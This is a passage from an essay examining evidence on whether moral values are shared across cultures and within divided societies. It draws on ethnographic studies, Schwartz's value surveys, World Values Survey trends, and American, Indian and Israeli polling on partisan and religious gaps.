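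The theory that Curry and his colleagues build on this is called morality-as-cooperation. It runs roughly:

1. People everywhere face the same few problems of cooperation.
2. Instinct, custom and invention have given them ways of behaving that solve these problems.
3. Morality consists of these solutions.
4. So people in every culture will consider these ways of behaving good.

The theory allows one kind of exception, where people may condemn a form of cooperation that gets in the way of a larger one. For example, they may condemn the loyalty of gang members who help each other rob a bank.

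To test step 4, the researchers used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They took 60 societies, including the Maasai, the Hopi, Highland Scots and Koreans, from a sample that covers six regions of the world. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. A search for passages about ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from books and articles published between 1704 and 2009.

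Curry and Mullins each read all of these paragraphs and noted whether any of seven cooperative behaviours appeared as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, reviewed the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two considered relevant. The three then discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all. Of the 962 moral judgments they recorded, 961 were favourable.

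| Behaviour | Societies where the record shows approval | Societies with no evidence either way |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 6 |
| Helping relatives | 47 | 13 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 16 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 17 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 25 |
| Being brave | 32 | 28 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 9 | 51 |

The one unfavourable judgment comes from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that people there admired someone who stole openly, because it showed that he was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk describe respect for property as good, so the islanders seem to have generally valued it but made an exception for thieves who were bold enough.

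These figures are impressive, but the method made unfavourable judgments hard to find. Under the instructions, readers counted any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, so an ethnographer's passing use of such a phrase added to the total, whatever the people he was describing thought. Still, a society that despised courage or thought it wrong to help one's brother would probably have stood out, and the researchers found none.

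Curry has sometimes claimed more than this. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* quotes him as saying, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The article calls the seven behaviours "plausible candidates for universal moral rules", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to the archive's other 196 societies, for a total of 256. They compiled a dictionary of words connected with each of the seven values and had a computer count those words in ethnographers' accounts of morality. Most of the seven values appeared in most societies, in every region, with minor differences by region and by how societies got their food. On the original 60 societies, the program's results matched the hand coding reasonably well. The larger sample addresses the worry that 60 societies were too few,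 but not doubts about the archive or the choice of values, because both studies used the same ones.

### Silence in the record

For most of the values, the archive contains no evidence from a good number of societies, and for fairness it contains none from 51 of the 60. Curry and his colleagues think the true number of societies with each value is probably higher, because the ethnographers weren't looking for these seven values and recorded them only by chance, and because the readers found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The readers also counted fairness only when people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, which left out a great deal of praise for sharing in general.

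According to Curry and colleagues' overview of earlier research, Nancy Thornhill found in 1991 that only 33 of 129 societies explicitly prohibited incest. Few people would conclude that the other 96 approved of it, since they may have had no need to state a rule against it.

But missing evidence can't count as agreement either. The finding that no society disapproves of fairness rests on 17 paragraphs about nine societies. People everywhere may well value fairness, but most of the evidence for that must come from elsewhere. One possible source is a set of experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which people in 15 small societies divided real money. In every society, some people shared it fairly even though they could have kept more.

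The researchers also could record only whether a value was present in a society, and they say they had no way to measure how strongly different members held it. When an ethnographer writes that a people honours obedience to its elders, he may have learned this from the elders. Yet that one sentence puts the whole society in the middle column of the table, which doesn't separately record the views of the young men who obeyed or the women nobody interviewed. So the study provides good evidence about the official morality of many societies, but hardly any about group-wise agreement within them.

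### Loyalty and the people outside the group

Even if everyone holds these seven values, some of them do little for a society of several identity groups. The behaviours counted as helping one's group include siding with it in a dispute, favouring its members, and going to war to defend it. For property, the readers looked for rules against stealing "from your group at least", so two neighbouring peoples who raid each other's cattle could both count as holding all seven values.

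None of the scholars who commented on the article raised this point, but later work on conflict between groups supports it. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025) says that group loyalty is present in all human societies and often distorts beliefs in favour of one's own side. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) attributes wars and genocides, such as the one in Rwanda in 1994, to group members cooperating against outsiders. Many of the killers in Rwanda presumably thought of themselves as brave, obedient and loyal.

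The gap between insiders and outsiders that Sissela Bok noticed in the common morality is worse among the seven values, because loyalty to one's own group requires people to treat outsiders differently, whereas a rule against killing could in principle extend to everyone. Deference to superiors is also an awkward value to share if one group has long been subordinate to another. The seven values don't include toleration or equality, and the philosopher David Wong, in his comment on the article, doubts that they leave room for autonomy, the freedom to follow one's own idea of a worthwhile life. Curry and his colleagues answer that autonomy may well be valuable without being part of morality. Their reply is consistent, but it means that the values their theory treats as universal leave out some that a state would need to protect minorities.

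The seven values include reciprocity and respect for property. Groups can extend both to each other in trade, but the evidence doesn't show how often they do.

### What the theory leaves out

Other commentators doubted that morality is only about cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care how others treat the dead and whom they have sex with, and that someone outraged by a man who has sex with a pig isn't objecting that the man cooperates badly. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mentioned the prohibition on killing cows in India and the widespread ban on selling kidneys, which prevents bargains that would benefit both sides.

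In their reply, Curry and colleagues suggest that sexual morality may be cooperation about sex. On this view, adultery breaks a contract, and attracting someone else's partner resembles theft. Similarly, Hindus may protect the cow because they see her as a mother, which would make the taboo a family value. This is ingenious, but if reverence for cows can count as loyalty to relatives, it is hard to think of a rule the theory couldn't explain. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust and purity.

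The omission matters because purity seems to be one of the values on which cultures differ most. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports on a questionnaire that researchers tested on 3,902 people in 19 countries. Answers about purity varied more between cultures than answers about the other moral concerns it covers, and people in societies that are less Western, educated and rich gave purity more weight. Curry and his colleagues tested only the values that their theory predicted, where they expected to find agreement, so their results can't show what share of morality people have in common.

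People also disagree about what the values on the list require. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other, and the players then judged two ways of dividing the pay. All of them valued fairness, but each thought the division that paid them more was fairer. Those who had done more of the work favored paying each player by the amount of work done, and those who had done less favored equal shares.

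Societies also ranked values differently. The researchers' impression from reading the paragraphs was that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. Wong observes that rankings can also differ within one tradition. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family and justice, but Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son must follow what is right rather than his father.

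### Good and bad people at eight sites

In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior* (2018), Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues asked about 650 people at eight sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. This let the participants choose which behaviours to mention, rather than leaving the choice to ethnographers or questionnaire designers. The participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Vanuatu and Fiji, herders and townspeople in the Tyva Republic in Siberia, and people of Indian descent in Mauritius.

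The researchers assumed that people mention first what matters most to them. An item in position *k* on a list of *n* items therefore scores

(*n* + 1 − *k*) / *n*

so that the first of five items scores 1 and the third scores 0.6. The average over all participants, counting zero for those who left the item out, shows how prominent it is in the group. Apart from general answers such as "has a good heart", the most prominent marks of a good person were generosity (0.18), helpfulness (0.17) and honesty (0.14). Those of a bad person were theft (0.26), dishonesty (0.16) and violence (0.15), followed by the use of drugs or alcohol.

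These scores are low, with only 36% of people mentioning theft and 28% mentioning generosity. People who didn't mention theft may still object to it, since they listed only five things and may not have thought of a value that seemed obvious. But the lists do cast doubt on any claim that everyone would see one short list as a summary of morality.

Two of the sites are in Fiji, which allows a small comparison between identity groups in one country. On Yasawa, an island of mostly Christian Fijians, the most prominent mark of a good person was going to church. In Lovu, a community of Hindus whose ancestors came from India, it was honesty. In both places, the most prominent mark of a bad person was theft. Two communities can't represent a country, but this pattern fits Walzer's account, which predicts agreement on what to prohibit and less agreement on what to admire. Agreement on prohibitions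 didn't prevent tension between the two ethnic groups, which contributed to coups in 1987 and 2000.

The same participants also played a game that gave them a chance to cheat. Each had 30 coins and two cups. One cup was for a stranger who lived far away, and the other was for the player in one round and for someone in the player's own community in the next. Before placing each coin, the player silently picked a cup, then rolled a die that determined whether the coin should go in that cup or the other one. Nobody else could know which cup the player had picked, so cheating could be detected only from the final split of coins. People who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty in their lists followed the rules slightly more often than others. Beliefs about a god who watches and punishes predicted honest play better than the lists did.

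So the values people name are weakly connected to how they act. The distant stranger always shared the player's religion and ethnic group, so the game tested honesty towards people far away but not towards people of another faith.

### Schwartz's order of values

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz used questionnaires to ask people to rate more than fifty values, such as "social order" or "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. He then sorted the values into ten types. Benevolence, for example, is concern for the people one deals with every day, while universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. He argued that the ten types form a circle in which adjacent types are compatible and opposite types conflict. For example, people who care a great deal about tradition tend to care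 less about stimulation.

Societies differ in which side of the circle they favour. From his early data on 20 countries, Schwartz (1992) concluded that tradition, conformity and benevolence mattered more in communal societies, while self-direction, stimulation and universalism mattered more in societies built on contracts between individuals. But when he and Anat Bardi looked for similarities, in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), they found more than they had expected. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, the average order was much the same:

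- Benevolence, self-direction and universalism came at the top.
- Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism came in the middle.
- Stimulation, tradition and power came at the bottom.

Schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54 ranked values in a similar order. In 83% of the samples, the correlation with the common order was at least 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

This is evidence of agreement in ranking, which has been rare. The declarations of 1948 and 1993 obtained agreement in name by not ranking the values. Schwartz and Bardi think societies rank values in a similar order because that order serves needs all societies have. In their view, groups teach benevolence first because they need their members to get along, and they discourage the pursuit of power because it sets members against one another.

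A correlation of 0.80 leaves more room for disagreement than it seems to, however. Suppose that the common order puts tradition ninth out of ten, and that a devout community moves it up to fourth, so that security, conformity, achievement, hedonism and stimulation each drop one place. The usual formula for comparing two rankings of ten items is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 990

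and here it gives 1 − 6 × (25 + 5) / 990, or about 0.82. The community would count among those that share the common order, even though it ranks tradition above security and its neighbours rank it near the bottom. In a society of distinct identity groups, the place of tradition is often exactly what the groups are arguing about.

The order also describes averages, and much of the evidence comes from teachers and students, who may value self-direction more than farmers or clergy do. Samples of the general population reduce this concern but cover fewer countries. The top value is also limited to benevolence towards people one knows. Universalism, which includes tolerance and the welfare of strangers, ranks high too, and this is perhaps the most encouraging result for those who hope that groups can live together. However, people rate their own values, and they may overstate their concern for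 justice because few like to say they don't care about it.

Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, asked how much of the variation in individuals' values depends on which country they live in. They used three datasets: Schwartz's survey of 41,968 teachers and students in 67 countries, a European survey of 42,359 people in 19 countries, and the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981, with answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. For most values, people in the same country differed from each other far more than the average person in one country differed from the average person in another. Conformity was the main exception, and the only type of value that seemed as though it might be part of a shared national culture.

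Fischer and Schwartz saw this as evidence against the idea that culture determines what people value. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "culture" in disputes over identity. If two Egyptians typically differ about as much as an Egyptian and a Dane, nobody can tell what an Egyptian immigrant values from his nationality. But if values within a country differ by identity group, small differences between countries would not make it easier for those groups to agree.

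### Forty years of divergence

Joshua Jackson and Dan Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, used the World Values Survey to test whether countries' values are becoming more alike. Many scholars, drawing on theories of modernisation, had expected trade, technology and the end of the Cold War to spread individual freedom around the world, or at least expected countries to adopt it as they grew richer. Others thought that countries would modernise in their own ways, or that old religious divisions would return.

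The data covered 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Jackson and Medvedev picked 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and measured the spread of those averages. If the spread grows over time, countries are diverging.

The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Answers diverged most on seven questions, which were about homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion, and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first round and the last, the spread grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for obedience. All seven questions concern how far a person may depart from what the group expects. Answers to questions about religion and tradition more generally did not clearly diverge faster or slower than answers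 to other questions.

Australians and Pakistanis have moved further apart on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When interviewers first asked, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose it. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Both countries became more accepting of divorce. On a scale from 0 ("never justifiable") to 1 ("always justifiable"), Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74, and Pakistan's from 0.10 to 0.15.

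Countries' values can therefore diverge without people rejecting each other's values. On some questions, most countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality on the same scale rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30, even though Hong Kong moved closer to Canada's 2000 level. The data can't show whether this is a temporary lag or a lasting difference. In Asia and Africa taken together, averages on the seven most divisive questions hardly moved.

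Wealth explains part of the pattern. Rich countries have similar values to one another, and the values of rich Western countries have moved furthest from those of the rest of the world. Jackson and Medvedev found that wealthier European countries had more unusual values, but they found no such connection in Asia or Africa. The prediction that prosperity would make everyone more tolerant of individual choices has been more accurate in the West than elsewhere.

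The values of neighbouring countries have become more alike. The association between two countries' geographic distance and the difference in their values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. The first comparison included only 11 countries, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Countries with similar religions also had similar values, even after allowing for wealth and geography.

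The set of countries in the survey changed from round to round, which could have produced a false trend, so Jackson and Medvedev separately analyzed 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. Values in these countries also diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, but did not change significantly after that. Other tests suggested that divergence slowed gradually rather than stopping at a particular date. It would therefore be wrong to project the trend from 1981 to 2022 into the future as if countries were still diverging at the earlier rate.

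### Goals, conduct and national averages

Schwartz and his colleagues found agreement, while Jackson and Medvedev found growing disagreement, partly in answers to the same survey. One explanation is that they were mostly studying different things. Schwartz asked how much a general goal matters in someone's life. The questions whose answers diverged most ask whether a particular kind of conduct can ever be justified. For example, a grandmother in Accra and a nurse in Stockholm might both put the welfare of the people close to them above everything else. The grandmother might condemn divorce because it hurts children, while the nurse defends it because it freed her sister from a miserable marriage. Both women rank the same value highest and base their view of divorce on it, but they apply it differently.

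People in different countries judge many concrete acts alike. In the 1970s, Graeme Newman asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia how serious various offences were, and found general agreement on how the offences ranked and what punishments were appropriate. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban (2013) analysed answers to the World Values Survey, which covered about 90 countries. According to the overview by Curry and colleagues, differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in answers about lying and similar breaches of cooperation, and 22% of the variation in answers about homosexuality and other matters of sex and reproduction.

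Both sorts of question are about conduct. Whether a question touches on sex, family or the end of life seems to divide countries more than how concrete it is. Governments showed the same pattern when they joined the convention on discrimination against women but exempted themselves from the articles on marriage. Obligations to relatives also vary more than one might expect of a universal value. In a study of 30 countries by James Georgas and colleagues, people everywhere felt a duty towards their families, but country accounted for 29% of the variation in how strongly they felt it.

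The other explanation is statistical. Fischer and Schwartz compared individuals, whereas Jackson and Medvedev compared national averages, and averages can move far apart while most of the variation remains inside countries. The variation between individuals is the sum of two parts, one between countries and one within them. So the share that country explains is

*B*² / (*B*² + *W*²)

where *B* is the spread of the national averages and *W* is the spread of individuals around their own country's average. Suppose that *W* is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that *B* is 0.10. Country then explains 0.01 / 0.1325, or about 8% of the variation. If the national averages move twice as far apart, so that *B* becomes 0.20, the share rises to 0.04 / 0.1625, or about 25%. Someone who studies averages will report that the gap between nations has doubled. Someone who studies individuals will report that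 three quarters of the disagreement is still between compatriots. Both will be right.

Even a share of 22%, like the one for sexual morality, leaves a great deal of overlap between countries. If one country's average is well above the world's (by one standard deviation of the national averages) and another's is equally far below, a random person from the first country will be more tolerant than a random person from the second about 77% of the time, and less tolerant about 23% of the time. This assumes that individual answers follow a bell curve.

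Whether the overlap between countries or the difference between their averages matters more depends on the purpose. The overlap matters more for predicting a stranger's values, because it makes her nationality an unreliable guide. But laws tend to follow majorities, so a modest difference between averages can decide whether a country recognises a marriage between two men or sends them to prison, even if a large minority disagrees with the law.

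Averages can also make a divided country look typical. Jackson and Medvedev found that the more a country's citizens disagreed with one another, the closer its average tended to be to the middle of the world's range. They give India and South Africa as examples. A country's average can fall in the middle because most of its people hold moderate views, or because its groups hold opposite views that cancel out.

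## Surveys of groups within one society

A country's average answer to a survey question cannot show whether the groups inside the country share values. The richest evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters have asked about values for decades and usually report the answers by party, race, religion and age. How much agreement they find depends heavily on how they ask the questions.

### Rating values and choosing between them

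In April 2025, Gallup and Aspen Ideas gave more than 2,000 American adults a list of 23 values. People ticked all the values that were important to them, then picked up to three of those as the most important. *'Family' Top Value for Americans* (Jones, 2025) reports that over 80% ticked respect, family, trustworthiness and freedom. Family was the most common pick for most important, at 49%, followed by freedom, health, integrity and faith at 26% to 30% each.

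The question's format partly explains that drop. If everyone picks three of the 23 values, the shares add up to 300%, so at most five values could get a majority, and the average share is 13%. By that standard 49% is high, and family came first in nearly every subgroup.

Faith divided people much more. It was a top value for 48% of Republicans, 21% of independents and 11% of Democrats. Among Americans who attend services every week, 76% chose it, while 65% chose family. Only half of all Americans had marked faith as important at all, which put it near the bottom of the longer list. A pollster looking for values that nearly everyone calls important would therefore drop faith, even though the most devout choose it more often than any other value.

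Full rankings show even less agreement. In *Is There a Culture War?* (2014), the political scientist William Jacoby studied how Americans in a 2006 election survey ranked seven values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order, morality, individualism and patriotism. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and Jacoby found enormous variety in the rankings and no consensus on fundamental principles. The differences followed political lines.

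Rankings can exaggerate disagreement, because someone who cares almost equally about freedom and security still has to put one of them first. Ratings tend to hide disagreement, because people can call every value important without choosing between them. Results also depend on how many response categories a pollster combines. Gallup (2023) found that in Wall Street Journal polls, the share of Americans calling money "very important" rose from 31% in 1998 to 43% in 2023, while the share calling it either "very" or "somewhat important" hardly changed, from 88% to 90%.

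People also agree more when a survey gives them a list of values than when they answer in their own words. *Yes, we're divided. But new AP-NORC poll shows Americans still agree* (Fields and Thomson DeVeaux, 2024) reports that about nine in ten US adults called the right to vote, equal protection under the law and the right to privacy important to the country's identity. In 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked an open question about what unites Americans. The most common answer, freedom or liberty, came from only two in ten.

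Pew Research Center's *6 facts about national pride in the U.S.* (2026) also asked people to answer in their own words. When asked what made them proud of their country, 32% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats mentioned freedom. The other Democrats may still value freedom, since people name only what comes to mind. One Democratic woman was proud that citizens could speak up about "the dictator that resides in the White House". Few Republicans would have picked that example, though most would presumably defend her right to say it.

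### What Americans believe they share

Pollsters can also ask people what they think their compatriots value. Gallup and With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in May 2026 (Maese, *Americans Say Courage Is Declining Nationwide*). Gallup titled its release on another part of the survey *In U.S., Three-Quarters Identify Shared Values*, but says in the summary that there is "little consensus on which values are widely shared" (quoted by the Christian website Sharper Iron, 2026).

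Those three-quarters are the 76% who named at least one value, from a list of twelve, that they believed most Americans share. The conservative site Hot Air (2026) quotes the details. No value had a majority. Freedom came first with 38%, then patriotism with 32% and service with 30%, while only 13% thought most Americans share a belief in honesty. The 76% therefore includes people who agree that most Americans share some value but disagree about which one.

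The survey also asked which three of the twelve values the country most needs today. RedState (2026), another conservative site, gives some of the answers by party:

| Value the country most needs | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 34% | 38% | 32% |
| Responsibility | 32% | 41% | 24% |
| Integrity | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Patriotism | 21% | 46% | 6% |

Honesty and integrity have similar support among Republicans and Democrats. Patriotism was the Republicans' first choice and the Democrats' last. The Democrats' first choice was equality (44%), which ranked eleventh among Republicans. Counting only these two groups, group-wise support for patriotism is 6%, although its total support, 21%, is no lower than that for courage.

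These answers are a poor guide to what people value in general, because the question is about what the country lacks. Someone who values patriotism but thinks the country already has plenty of it may well leave it out. The party in power probably affects the answers too. Pew found that in many countries people who don't support the governing party are more likely to say they aren't proud of their country, and Democrats answered this survey under a Republican president.

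Respondents agreed most widely that it is more important for Americans to respect different values than to share the same ones, with 79% choosing respect and 19% choosing sharing. Respect was the choice of 84% of Democrats, 81% of independents and 72% of Republicans. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes for a thin consensus on toleration. But the question did not specify which values deserve respect, and a respondent may have been thinking of the neighbours' church and not of how those neighbours discipline their daughters.

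Jones and Maese, in *Americans Show Consensus on Many Democracy-Related Matters*, give a better idea of how far the tolerance extends. In the summer of 2025, Gallup and the Kettering Foundation surveyed over 20,000 adults. About eight in ten agreed with each of several general principles: that political violence is never acceptable, that leaders should compromise, that the country benefits from a mix of cultures, and that everyone has a right to peaceful expression. Agreement disappeared when toleration had a price:

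- 33% would bar people with radical views from running for office, and 38% would not.
- 37% thought laws should follow what is best for the majority even if this harms minorities, and 32% disagreed.

Many people took neither side on these two questions. Nearly half of those who welcomed a mix of cultures also thought American culture had changed too fast over the past 25 years.

Support for compromise also depends on how the question is worded. It is lower when pollsters ask what makes someone a good citizen, according to Good Authority's *Most Americans don't see compromise as central to good citizenship* (2026). Perhaps people see compromise more as a job for politicians than as their own duty.

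Answers about national unity vary just as much. Gallup's *Americans Agree Nation Is Divided on Key Values* reports that in August 2024, 80% said Americans were greatly divided on the most important values, with every major subgroup between 74% and 83%. Brookings' *The civic consensus beneath America's political divide* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 74% told the UMass Poll that Americans have more in common than divides them. If the same people had answered both polls this way, at least 54% would have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people can have a great deal in common and still disagree about what matters most to them.

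### The distance between the parties

Agreement is much weaker on the questions that people vote about. Pew Research Center has long asked about political values, meaning general attitudes on matters such as guns, race, immigration and the role of government. Its *Partisan Polarization Surges in Bush, Obama Years* (2012) found that the average difference between Republicans and Democrats on 48 such questions grew from 10 percentage points in 1987 to 18 in 2012. *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions* (2019) found an average gap of 39 points on a set of 30 questions. Pew had changed the questions and moved from telephone to online interviews, so these figures do not show that the gap doubled in seven years. But Pew also found that the gap had more than doubled since 1994.

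Other groups were much closer together in 2019. The average gap was 17 points between white and nonwhite adults, 14 between people who regularly attend religious services and people who don't, and 6 between men and women. At least for political values, these figures support Lawrence Blum's claim that racial groups differ less in their values than people think. People who share one identity can also differ along another, as Amartya Sen would expect. Black Democrats were much more likely than white Democrats to connect morality with belief in God, and less likely to say that same-sex marriage had been good for society.

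Newer surveys ask different questions and still find wide gaps between the parties. In the 2025 survey by Gallup and Kettering, 72% of Republicans said people should be responsible for meeting their own basic needs, while 69% of Democrats said the government should. PRRI's *As the Nation Marks 250th Birthday* reports that between 2011 and 2026, the share who thought the values of Islam conflict with American values rose from 63% to 76% among Republicans and fell from 40% to 30% among Democrats, doubling the gap from 23 points to 46. People who value religious freedom may therefore disagree about whether it covers Muslims.

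Party gaps can also grow without anybody changing their mind, if people move to the party where most members share their view. Political scientists call this sorting. Suppose a country of 100 people is evenly split over some policy. One party has 30 supporters of it and 20 opponents, and the other has 20 supporters and 30 opponents, so the gap is 20 points. If 15 opponents move from the first party to the second and 15 supporters move from the second to the first, the first party has 45 supporters and 5 opponents, and the second has the reverse. The gap is now 80 points, although the country is as evenly split as before.

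Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people by their answers instead of their party. David Young and colleagues did this in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (2026), using American election surveys since 1988. Their program divides people into two clusters so that each person's answers are as close as possible to their cluster's average. The distance between the clusters grew mostly after 2008, so the wider party gap isn't only the result of sorting.

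Two clusters are a simplification, however. Pew Research Center (2026) used a November 2025 survey to sort Americans into nine groups by their political and cultural values. A few groups were strongly ideological and politically active, but most people belonged to groups in what Pew calls a large, "politically messy center". Many people in this center clearly preferred one party without sharing all of its values.

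People who disagree about political values may still agree on particular policies. In the broadcast interview *Despite political divide, Americans often 'speak in one voice'* (Desjardins, Midura and Adams, 2026), the pollster Steven Kull describes agreement between the parties on more than 100 policies. On immigration, he finds that both sides would deport criminals but let other long-settled immigrants stay legally if they paid a penalty and the taxes they owed. This resembles Stephen Toulmin's experience on the commission for research ethics, whose members agreed more easily about cases than about principles. But we can't tell from a list of 100 agreements how many disagreements there are, or which of them decide elections.

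### How much two groups overlap

Siena College Research Institute's *Americans Share The Same Values* (2021) scored 6,077 Americans from 0 to 100 on equality, liberty and progress. The averages for the left, the right and the centre were within six points of each other on all three values. That gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ within each group. Six points is a smaller difference if individuals typically vary by 20 points than if they vary by 10.

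Statisticians therefore divide the gap by the spread of individuals (the standard deviation) and call the result *d*. If answers in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, one can draw the two curves on one graph and ask how much of their area coincides. The curves cross halfway between the two averages, at a distance of *d*/2 from each. The shared area consists of the part of each curve that extends past this crossing point. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, each part is Φ(−|*d*|/2), so

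overlap = 2Φ(−|*d*|/2).

A gap of *d* = 0.3 gives an overlap of 88%, and *d* = 1 gives 62%. In the Siena example, a six-point gap would mean an overlap of 88% if the spread were 20, and 76% if it were 10.

Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead used a measure of this kind in *A New Way to Look at the Data* (2019). They compared the answers of 86,272 people on 22 variables, including moral attitudes, values and trust. They grouped people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination, and found that pairs of groups were on average more than 90% similar. They argue that researchers report differences and neglect similarities, which gives readers a false impression of how far apart groups are. They did not compare political parties, where the American gaps are widest.

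For a question with only two possible answers, the overlap is 100% minus the gap. Pew's average gap of 39 points would therefore be an overlap of 61%. A journalist could accurately report either that the parties are 39 points apart or that they are 61% alike.

Two groups can overlap heavily even when their members disagree. If both parties are split evenly on abortion, they overlap completely, yet half of each party disagrees with the other half. Overlap measures how similar two groups are, not whether almost everyone in either group holds a value.

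The overlap between groups can also look higher when one considers each value separately. If two groups differ by *d* = 0.3 on each of ten unrelated values, the overlap is 88% on every one. But on a score that combines all ten, the gap is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and the overlap falls to about 64%. An observer who knows a person's answers to all ten questions can therefore guess her group more accurately than one who knows only a single answer.

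A moderate difference between two groups' averages can produce a large difference in how many of their members are highly committed. Suppose two groups differ by *d* = 1 on devotion to tradition, and only people at least two standard deviations above the less traditional group's average will organise a protest. About 2% of that group qualify, against 16% of the other. The groups overlap by 62%, but most of the organisers come from the more traditional group. Organisers are also the people outsiders are most likely to see.

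Finally, overlap has the same faults as the ratings used to calculate it. Two people who both rate equality at 6 out of 7 may mean different things by it, but the formula counts their answers as identical.

### Perception gaps and hostility

Americans often fail to notice how much the two parties agree. In 2023, NORC and Starts With Us, an organisation that works against political polarisation, asked people how important six principles were to them: learning from the past, treating people who differ with compassion and respect, taking personal responsibility, enforcing the law fairly, having a representative government, and holding that government accountable. Al Arabiya's *US Democrats and Republicans share core values but still distrust each other* reports that about 90% of each party rated each principle very or extremely important, but only about a third thought the other party's members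 would do the same. For example, 90% of Democrats said they valued government accountability, but only 31% of Republicans thought Democrats did.

This is a perception gap, but those numbers don't directly measure its size. The 31% is the share of Republicans who credit Democrats with the value, not the Republicans' estimate of how many Democrats hold it. If every Republican believed that just under half of Democrats cared about accountability, all of them could answer "no", and the figure would be zero. A better method is to ask for estimates, as More in Common, another organisation that studies division, did in *The Perception Gap* (2019). On average, Democrats and Republicans thought that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30% did.

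Religious groups misjudge one another in similar ways. More in Common's *Promising Revelations* draws on conversations and surveys with more than 6,000 Americans. It disputes the beliefs that evangelical Christians care mainly about politics and that religious people are mostly intolerant.

Some of what looks like misperception may be a real disagreement. People rate themselves by what they believe and others by what they see them do. A Democrat who watches Republicans defend a president she considers lawless may conclude that they don't value accountability. The Republicans may sincerely value it and think that the president is holding a corrupt bureaucracy to account. She would then be wrong about their values, but correcting her would not settle their disagreement over how accountability applies to the president.

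Hostility between the parties has grown faster than most differences in values. American election surveys ask people to rate each party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2022) found that the average partisan rated their own side about 27 points above the other in 1978 and about 56 points above in 2020. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarisation, to distinguish it from disagreement over issues. The political scientist Lilliana Mason told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that most Americans are fairly moderate, but leaders have stirred them up to hate people who differ from them in culture, race and religion.

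Shared values don't always reduce hostility, and can even give people a reason for it. In PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* (2026), 68% of Americans said the country was in real danger of losing important democratic rights, including 86% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. The two parties probably blame different people. In PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), 90% of Democrats agreed that President Trump is a potentially dangerous dictator, while 77% of Republicans saw him as a strong leader who should have the power he needs. If people on each side are convinced that the other is destroying democracy, they may hate each other more because they care deeply about it.

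Americans are similarly gloomy about the country's morals. In May 2026, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats still disagreed widely on whether the government should promote moral values.

### India and Israel

American parties are unusual identity groups because people can leave them fairly easily. In India and Israel, the main divisions are between religious groups, which most people are born into.

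For *Religion in India* (2021), Pew Research Center interviewed 29,999 adults face to face, mostly before the pandemic. In the survey, 84% said that respecting all religions was very important to being truly Indian, and 80% said that respecting other religions was a very important part of their own religious identity. Majorities of both Hindus and Muslims held these views. About nine in ten in each group felt very free to practise their religion.

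The same people wanted to keep their distance from other religious groups. Two thirds of Hindus and four fifths of Muslims said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying outside the religion. More than a third of Hindus did not want a Muslim neighbour. Nearly two thirds of Hindus also said that being Hindu was very important to being truly Indian, which is hard to reconcile with equal respect for everybody else.

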